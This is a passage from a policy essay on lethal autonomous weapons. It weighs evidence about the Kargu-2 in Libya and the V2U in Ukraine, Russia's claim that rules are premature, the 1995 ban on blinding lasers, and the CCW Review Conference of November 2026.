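The main difficulty is that, as Kallenborn remarked, the drone looks the same in either mode. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, made the same point in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. A soldier watching a Kargu-2 dive towards him could not have told whether it had a live connection to an operator, and examining the hardware afterwards would not always show clearly what it could do.

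Even a radio intercept would not prove whether a person was controlling the drone when it attacked. If the drone transmitted video until it struck, a person could have been in control, but the signal doesn't show that anyone was. If it was silent, the operator may have marked the target a few seconds earlier and left the software to finish the flight. An investigator would need the drone's software settings and its log of the attack, or an honest account from the operator. The log may well be destroyed with the drone, and the operator's army has little reason to let investigators question its people.

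UNIDIR declined to say whether the weapons in Libya were autonomous. It argued that if their software only locked onto and tracked a target through the camera, they were more like heat-seeking missiles, but if they could carry out every step of an attack and tell many kinds of target apart, they would fall within most definitions of LAWS. It guessed that the drones were somewhere in between, probably able to recognise people and vehicles but unable to set priorities among objectives or make legal judgements. Elena Panina of RUSSTRAT took a similar view, calling the Libyan case "quasi-autonomous".

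Both set a higher standard than the Red Cross or the Pentagon, neither of which requires a weapon to make legal judgements before it counts as autonomous. If a Kargu-2 in Libya recognised a person and attacked without anyone picking that person out, it met their definitions, however crude its software was. The disagreement about Libya is therefore partly about the facts and partly about the definition, and better evidence would resolve only the factual part.

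Autonomous use of a weapon is hard to prove even when it has taken place. The lack of proof that lethal autonomous weapons exist, which Russia's delegates complained of in 2019 and 2021, is therefore weak evidence that they do not exist.

### What manufacturers advertise

Arms companies have an incentive to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy when selling it and to play it down when accused of using it. UNIDIR suggests that contractors' grand claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as malign users' denials.

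Russia faced this problem before Turkey did. In 2017, Paul Scharre contrasted its diplomats' statements with its arms companies' claims. That July, the rifle maker Kalashnikov had announced a gun module that it said used neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. The announcement does not refute the diplomats, because a company can advertise a product before it works, and "decisions" may mean only picking out possible targets for a soldier to approve. It is better evidence of what Russian industry was trying to build than of what it had built.

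In its recent advertising, STM claims much more than Güleryüz did in 2021. In a press release of 24 July 2025, STM (2025) described a film in which six Kargus flew in formation and found a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel. The swarm then divided itself, and the three drones with anti-personnel warheads dived at the people while the three with armour-piercing warheads dived at the vehicle. STM says that the drones detect, classify and rank targets and divide them among themselves, and that each drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit.

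If STM's description is accurate, the drones selected what to attack, rather than only steering themselves to a target that a person had chosen. But the demonstration was staged for an arms fair, and STM does not say whether an operator had to approve the attack before the drones dived.

A second release from STM (2025), issued the same day, shows why that omission matters. In it, Güleryüz calls a Kargu that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but in the field test the drone located the pilot of a hostile drone from antenna signals and then dived "under operator control". The company uses "autonomous" for a weapon whose strike a person controls, so the word in its other advertising is weak evidence that a weapon attacks without human control.

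People carry drone controllers, unlike the radars that a Harpy seeks. A weapon that homes in on a controller's signal is therefore targeting the person carrying it, and this weapon comes with an anti-personnel warhead. Civilians own drone controllers too.

In STM's *KARGU Receives Advanced Electronic Warfare Capabilities*, Güleryüz says that the Kargu now operates across 15 countries. The figure reflects how widely armies have bought the drone, but it doesn't show how many of them let it choose targets.

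### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong reason to want autonomy, because jamming often cuts a pilot's radio link to a small attack drone as it nears the target. Developers have responded with software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and strikes it even if the signal drops.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This kind of autonomy is well documented, but it does not meet the functional definition because a person still chooses the target. Bondar did not think Ukraine had yet reached full autonomy.

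The evidence for weapons that choose their own targets is weaker. In October 2023 New Scientist reported claims by the Ukrainian company Saker that its Scout drone could find and attack targets by itself and could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. Unlike STM, Saker said that its drone had attacked without an operator, in small-scale use by Ukrainian forces, but this was a developer's claim about its own product.

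The most specific claim about a Russian system comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which said in June 2025 that Russian forces were using an attack drone called the V2U around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine, and that it could search for and select targets with artificial intelligence. The agency identified the drone's computer as a Chinese board with an American Nvidia processor. These parts make the claim plausible, since a drone controlled entirely by a pilot does not need so much computing power, but they do not show whether anyone approved the target in a particular attack. The agency is also not a neutral source, because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

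If the Ukrainian agency is right, Russia has fielded a weapon that meets both the Red Cross's definition and the Pentagon's. Russia could still tell the GGE that the V2U is not a LAWS, because the drone destroys itself when it strikes, which makes it a munition under the most natural reading of Russia's definition.

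## If no such weapon existed, would rules be premature?

Even if Russia is right that no lethal autonomous weapons exist yet, and the Harpy, the Kargu-2 and the V2U do not qualify, governments that want to delay rules would still need a reason, because states can regulate a weapon before anyone has it. Russia has offered several reasons, and some Western scholars have defended similar ones.

### The case for waiting

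One reason to think so is that a weapon nobody has seen is hard to define. In its 2018 paper, the Russian Federation warned the GGE against "hasty decisions" on a definition while the technology was still changing. The worry is reasonable, because somebody drafting a treaty in 2013 with a walking robot in mind could easily have written a text that covered a warship's missile defences but not cheap quadcopters.

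Early rules might also hamper civilian technology, since a delivery robot and a weapon can share much of their software. Russia warned of such harm in the 2017 paper that Thubron quotes.

Russia also thinks that more autonomy can make weapons more accurate and reduce accidental strikes on civilians. In 2018 it gave the example of using guided rather than unguided bombs against the same target. If autonomy could bring a similar improvement, a ban adopted now would prevent it before anyone had measured it.

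Finally, any such weapons would already be subject to IHL, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. The GGE concluded in 2017 that this law applies fully to all weapons, including any future LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Russia goes further and considers the law sufficient. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explains a vote against a UN resolution on LAWS, says that the answer to all concerns lies first of all in applying existing law fully and in good faith.

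Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, made a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch. He thought his opponents had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in open desert. He argued that banning such systems based on guesses about their future form would rule out uses that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do.

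The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also opposed a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, which would make it hard to say where a ban should begin and even harder to check whether anyone was obeying it. But they wanted governments to start developing common standards early.

Their account of gradual change poses a problem for anyone who wants to wait until the weapons exist before regulating them. If armies automate one function after another, there may be no particular day on which the first lethal autonomous weapon appears.

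Only one of these reasons, the difficulty of defining the weapons, depends much on the weapons not existing yet. If IHL is sufficient for a weapon before it exists, for example, it should still be sufficient afterwards.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's members have already banned one weapon early. On 13 October 1995, at their first Review Conference, they adopted Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons.

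The protocol prohibits states from using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone, even if blinding is only one of the weapons' combat functions. It does not forbid states to develop or manufacture them. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not eyes behind binoculars. States may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, and do not break the protocol if such a lawful use happens to blind someone.

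China said afterwards that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was the first time in history that states had prohibited an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it. But companies had already developed such weapons. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, names five American systems: Stingray, Outrider, Dazer, Cobra and the Laser Countermeasure System. A Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable laser weapon called the ZM-87. Peters attended the conference for Human Rights Watch and supported the ban, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate how developed the weapons were. She writes that states banned them before "widescale deployment".

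The precedent therefore gives only modest support to banning a weapon that exists nowhere, but better support to regulating one that a few companies have built and few armies have fielded. Campaigners now place autonomous weapons roughly in the second category. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported activists as saying that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few conflict zones, but not yet widely.

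The American position also changed quickly in 1995. Peters writes that the United States had "steadfastly opposed any restrictions" on laser weapons during the preparatory talks, after two decades of developing them. On 1 September the Pentagon renounced the use of lasers designed to blind people, and six weeks later the conference adopted the protocol.

### How far the comparison holds

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that the debate over blinding lasers had raised the same concerns as the one over autonomous weapons, and some of the parallels are close.

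Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons could both spread cheaply. The Red Cross told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle", and in 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". An expert meeting in 1991 had concluded that rich countries' monopoly on the lasers would last 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The same reasoning applies to small attack drones, perhaps more strongly, since many countries already make them.

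The parallel also holds for civilian technology. In 1995, Japan, Italy and the United States wanted assurances that a ban would not affect other lasers, and it has not. Armies still guide weapons with lasers, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight.

The drafters managed this although blinding lasers are hard to distinguish physically from other lasers. Peters notes that the rangefinder on the American M1 Abrams tank works at 1,064 nanometres, well within the band of wavelengths most dangerous to the retina. A rangefinder can therefore injure an eye too, and the protocol distinguishes it from a blinding weapon by what its makers designed it to do. States could draw a similar line between software for a delivery robot and software for choosing human targets. Russia's worry about civilian technology is a good reason to draft such a line carefully, but the laser protocol suggests that states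 need not delay regulation because of it.

One of the 1995 arguments is also a reply to the claim that existing law is enough. Sweden thought blinding lasers were already unlawful but still wanted a protocol, because a general principle "does not suffice" when states need a definite conclusion about a new weapon. India also considered the lasers unlawful and saw this as a reason to adopt a protocol. Everyone in the GGE can agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether a particular attack by one is legal.

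Russia replied in 2017 that precedents for early bans exist, but that LAWS are a much wider and less understood class of weapon. It is right that the class is wider. Blinding lasers cause a specific injury, permanent blindness, which a doctor can diagnose. Autonomy is a way of choosing targets that engineers could build into a drone, a torpedo or a machine gun, and the victim's wounds would look the same whoever or whatever had made the choice. Human Rights Watch admits that "blinding lasers" refers to a certain type of weapon and "fully autonomous weapon" to a broad class. It also wanted to ban the development of autonomous weapons, while Protocol IV does not ban the development of blinding lasers.

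States could start by regulating some lethal autonomous weapons rather than the whole class. The Red Cross, for example, has proposed prohibiting those that target people.

The claim that humankind understands these weapons only approximately has also weakened. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The agreement was conditional on the rest of the text, and states could still argue over which systems fit. Even so, the group, which includes Russia and works by consensus, had agreed on a description of weapons that Russia said in 2018 nobody could yet describe.

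Armies also want autonomous weapons more than they wanted blinding lasers. American military studies called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers", so the Pentagon did give something up in 1995. But lasers need a clear line of sight, and a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Autonomy offers armies much more, as the jamming in Ukraine has shown. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to revolutionise warfare and concludes that a ban is all the more urgent. That may be true, but their military value also makes a ban harder to get, because states give up marginal weapons more readily.

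This difference largely explains why the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has been so hard to repeat. But it does not show that rules would be premature, because states have a reason to refuse rules on a useful weapon whenever those rules are proposed.

### When would the right moment be?

If Russia accepted that the V2U is a lethal autonomous weapon, it could no longer argue that rules should wait because no such weapon exists. It could still oppose a treaty by arguing that IHL covers the V2U and that the drone hits its targets more accurately than a tired pilot would. Russia has relied on such arguments in its papers since 2019.

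One objection to waiting is that the right moment for rules never comes. Rules seem premature while the weapons are hypothetical, but once the weapons exist, armies depend on them and have evidence, or say they have, that they work well. Experts whom the Red Cross brought together in 1989 warned that once weapons exist, and especially if they are cheap and widely available, people are very likely to use them in "undesirable and illegal ways".

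The Russian Federation's 2018 paper makes the charge harder to dismiss. Russia wanted any definition to allow for the fact that society's attitude to a technology can change "as more operating experience is gained". That is sensible for technology in general, but if states should wait for operating experience of autonomous weapons, somebody has to use the weapons first, and a preventive ban becomes impossible in principle.

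Russia's defenders can answer that these are independent reasons. Lawyers often argue that a client was not there and that, if he was, he broke no law. Losing the first point does not make the second dishonest. Russia's 2018 paper also contains both arguments, so Russia did not invent the newer one when the older one ran into trouble. Campaigners are in a similar position, because their main objection, that machines should not decide whom to kill, does not depend on whether the weapons exist yet.

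I think this answer is sound but limited. Even if Russia is wrong that these weapons don't exist, it can still oppose a treaty. But it would then have to defend its other reasons on their merits, and calling a treaty "premature" doesn't do that. Evidence could test the claim that autonomy spares civilians, for instance. Armies would have to record whom their autonomous weapons hit and compare the results with those of similar weapons under human control. A government waiting in good faith for that evidence could say what result would change its mind, but Russia's 2018 paper doesn't specify one.

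Some governments seem to have meant "not yet" when they said "premature". France and Germany both called a prohibition premature in 2017. In October 2026 they were among 50 states that asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

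The 50 states wanted a group of experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year. The CCW's 128 parties were due to decide on this proposal at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

The prospects for agreement were poor. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that diplomats doubted the GGE would agree on international rules. The group still adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair presented it to the committee preparing the conference (United Nations, 2026), but the report left open whether its elements would ever become binding.

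At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and New Zealand pressed for negotiations to produce a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account is hearsay because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold reports that a clear majority supported a slower version of the plan, with a protocol by 2028.

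By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of that proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the majority began making concessions, offering a "framework protocol", then an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

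The states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028. The instrument need not be binding, and any one state can block it.

The change from earlier mandates is small. In 2021 the members told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (CCW, 2025). The group has now moved on to the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she granted that it might fall short. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to the Associated Press that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

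The reported American objections were about the kind of rules, not the timing. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. The United States also supported further work towards a non-binding instrument, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

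Russia's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, still said that it was "premature to argue that the time has supposedly come" for restrictions or prohibitions. Løvold writes that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly gave a more practical reason in the hallways, that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. None of these accounts describes Russia or the United States arguing that the weapons do not exist, though a delegate could have said so in the closed sessions. The draft final report that EconoTimes described on 20 November did not name any government as responsible for the deadlock.
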